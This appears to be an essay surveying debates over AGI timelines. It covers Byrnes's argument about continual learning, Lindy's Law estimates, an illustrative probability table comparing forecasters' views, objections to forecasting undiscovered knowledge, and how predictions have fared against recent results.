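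Byrnes proposes training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. The model would then be given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked difficult questions that the books do not answer. He predicts that the model would fail.

His reason is how such models compute. Before writing each token, a model passes its context window through a fixed number of layers, each building on the ones below. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has to work through this whole chain within its layers. It then writes a token and starts again with the same weights, so the textbook is no easier to process than before. A student finds the same textbook easier every week because her brain is changing.

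One of Byrnes's opponents replies that a model can explain a new idea to itself in writing. If it works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, its early layers can process that explanation on the next pass, leaving the later layers for something harder. Training could teach a model to write explanations it can use, and to notice when it has not understood one. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook is good enough to make eigenvectors understandable in a single pass.

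Nobody had run the experiment when they had this discussion. Lampinen and colleagues' results are weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because their models sometimes generalised better from facts in the context window than from facts trained into the weights. But the evidence is indirect, because the tests involved reversing a statement or combining a few facts, which does not require learning many new concepts that build on one another.

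The dispute may not matter for many jobs. A model that already understands fires and refunds can act on the manager's warning about the lamp without learning a new concept, as long as it has the relevant note when it needs it. Byrnes's argument is more relevant to definitions of AGI that include founding a new science than to those that require only competent clerical work.

Byrnes does not regard an AI's success at eight-hour programming tasks as a sign that it can learn. He estimates that a model has read at least as much code as a person could in a century of reading day and night, and thinks such a person could do these tasks by recombining what they knew. A commenter worries that the same reasoning would have led people ten years ago to say that a language model could never do eight hours of a programmer's work.

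### Retraining and automated research

Developers might avoid the problem by replacing each model before it has too much to remember. Another commenter on Byrnes's post estimates that someone who talks a lot, such as a teacher, speaks about ten million tokens a year. A context window of that size could hold a year of conversations at work. If developers also trained the useful lessons into a new model every few months, each model would have to remember them only until the next one replaced it.

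This would satisfy Open Philanthropy's definition, which lets developers do the teaching. This approach works best for lessons that are useful everywhere. A company with private rules might need its own version of the model, and would have to teach those rules again each time it moved to a newer model.

AGI could also arrive early if AI research were automated, so that machines could find whatever is still missing. The writer who disagrees with Byrnes about notes doubts that this needs much continual learning. Statistics, deep learning and the engineering of fast programs are well-developed fields, and models learn them in training. Many remaining improvements also need hardly any new ideas. Even the expert that forgets overnight could do some of this work if somebody else kept the results.

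But many small improvements might not add up to a new way of learning. If Byrnes is right that current models are bad at forming new concepts, a new way of learning is the kind of discovery they would be least able to make, though they may not need to make it if he is wrong. Automated research therefore brings forward the arrival of AGI most if what is missing can be built with fairly ordinary engineering.

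### How long a new paradigm would take

People often assume that if language models cannot become AGI, then AGI must be far away. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that this does not follow. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In the version that matches his figures, if *t* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least *s* more years for the next is

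*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years before he wrote. The chance of waiting at least another nine years for an equally important idea is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. The chance of waiting at least three is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that the idea comes within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

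Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter, because there are now far more researchers and AI will increasingly help them. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computers for the next idea.

The rule's forecast depends heavily on how large the missing idea is. Alexander's list of breakthroughs also includes step-by-step reasoning in 2024 and the multi-layer neural network in 1967. The rule gives an even chance of an advance comparable to the first within two years, and of one comparable to the second within 59. The next big idea might also have nothing to do with memory, so the chance of a new paradigm that leads to AGI is lower than his 25%, which covers any new paradigm.

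Byrnes agrees with the sceptics that language models will not become AGI, but he doesn't conclude that AGI is far off. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a new paradigm might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence, whereas *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, requires millions. Byrnes knows that his estimate is unusual, and progress in language models so far has not followed this pattern.

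Byrnes defended a more modest version in October 2025 against a sceptic who put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. He pointed out that language models went from an obscure idea in 2018 to solving olympiad mathematics problems seven years later, a prediction that would have sounded absurd in 2018. The sceptic replied that those seven years had not produced AGI. That is true but doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%, because one example of very fast progress is enough to make another conceivable. Byrnes's median date was somewhat later than 2032.

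Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Under Lindy's Law, the chance of another idea as big as the transformer by the end of 2027 is only about 14%. His 25% estimate for 2027 must therefore include some chance that language models are enough for AGI, or that the next big idea comes sooner than Lindy's Law predicts.

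### A calculation with two conditions

To illustrate how much a view about memory can change a forecast, suppose AI has a 0.7 chance of reaching broad human-level skill by 2030 and a 0.5 chance of having human-like memory by then.

If broad skill (probability 0.7) and human-like memory (probability 0.5) are independent, the chance that AI has both is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If they are as closely linked as possible, AI has broad skill in every future in which it has human-like memory, so the chance of both is 0.5. They might be linked because the same research produces both, or because broad skill requires good memory.

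Now suppose there is also a 0.4 chance that substitutes such as notes and long context windows are good enough. In the independent case, the probability becomes

0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.49.

The people in this dispute would change different parts of the calculation. The new values in the table are also invented, and show only the direction in which each view would change the result.

| Whose view | Change to the calculation | Result |
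|---|---|---|
| Amodei, if longer context windows are enough | Substitutes suffice: 0.9 instead of 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Starting point | None | 0.49 |
| Alexander, if AGI needs a new paradigm for memory | Human-like memory: 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Byrnes | Substitutes suffice: 0 | 0.35 |
| Patel | Substitutes suffice: 0; human-like memory: 0.4 | 0.28 |
| A sceptic about generalisation | Broad skill: 0.2 instead of 0.7 | 0.14 |
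| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | A further condition on cost, with probability 0.2 | 0.10 |

Byrnes would probably also reject the assumption that the two conditions are independent, since he thinks real understanding comes from the same process as lasting learning. If the conditions were linked as closely as possible, his result would be 0.5 instead of 0.35. Someone who defines AGI purely by performance would drop the memory condition and get 0.7.

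The two lowest results come from doubts about skill and cost, not memory. A person who thinks current models only recombine their training data will expect AGI to arrive late even if someone solves continual learning soon.

### Predicting knowledge that nobody has

Some people reject all these numbers. They draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, because anyone who could would already have it. On this view, if AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, nobody can predict when it will arrive. Extending a trend is no better than prophecy without a theory of what causes it. Probabilities make sense only when one can list the possible outcomes, as with poker hands, and one cannot list possible discoveries.

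The argument is right about the content of future discoveries, but a forecast of AGI does not have to describe how AGI will work. One can be nearly certain that mathematicians will prove new theorems next year without knowing any of the proofs. The date of a particular discovery is much harder to predict, which is a good reason to forecast a wide range of dates. Some dates are still more reasonable than others, since a problem with thousands of researchers and huge computers is more likely to be solved soon than one that nobody is working on.

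The probability in such a forecast measures a person's confidence, and assigning one does not require a complete list of possible discoveries. People need judgements like this whenever they act. A student considering ten years of training in accountancy has to decide how seriously to take the chance that machines will do the job before she qualifies, even if she never puts a number on it. Byrnes compares ignoring AGI because it might not come soon to leaving a heater next to the curtains because the house might not burn down.

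The objection also applies to confident scepticism. Some who say that guessing the date is hopeless also say that AGI is very unlikely within five or ten years, which is itself a judgement about when the missing knowledge will arrive. The objection would also be much weaker if scaling up existing methods were enough, because AGI might then not depend on any deep new idea.

This criticism is strongest against forecasts that are falsely precise. Lindy's Law can give two years or 59 years depending on which breakthrough one starts from, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 0.4% would be very different with a shorter list of required steps. Such numbers help show where people disagree, but they are not measurements.

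### How the forecasts have held up

Patel's dates, Karpathy's decade and the 2043 deadline have not yet passed, but some of the reasons for the late forecasts have already weakened. The sceptic who argued with Byrnes in October 2025 suggested that language models would fail at a video game they had never seen, and noted that the models had made no novel scientific discovery. Within about a year, the best reported score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from below 1% to 100%, and OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The games are simple and mathematicians may yet find a mistake in the proof, but both results are far from what the sceptic expected.

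Optimists have made mistakes too. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By October he was saying this was true at Anthropic and several companies it worked with. People still argue about whether he originally meant all code or only Anthropic's. If he meant all code, the prediction failed.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected early systems to be expensive and uneven, and this looks correct so far. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra cost far more per ARC-AGI-3 game than a human tester, and it did much worse at using some office software than at research mathematics.

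Events have done less to settle the dispute about memory. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that harnesses have made notes and summaries much more useful, which supports the view that such substitutes will be enough. But most released models still have fixed weights, and the games last minutes. The same sceptic proposed a harder test, in which an AI would have to pass for a human employee while working remotely for three months and dealing with colleagues only by email and chat. If a system passed with fixed weights and good notes, that would be strong evidence against Patel's view that AI needs a better way to learn on the job, though Byrnes could still reply that the job had required no new concepts.
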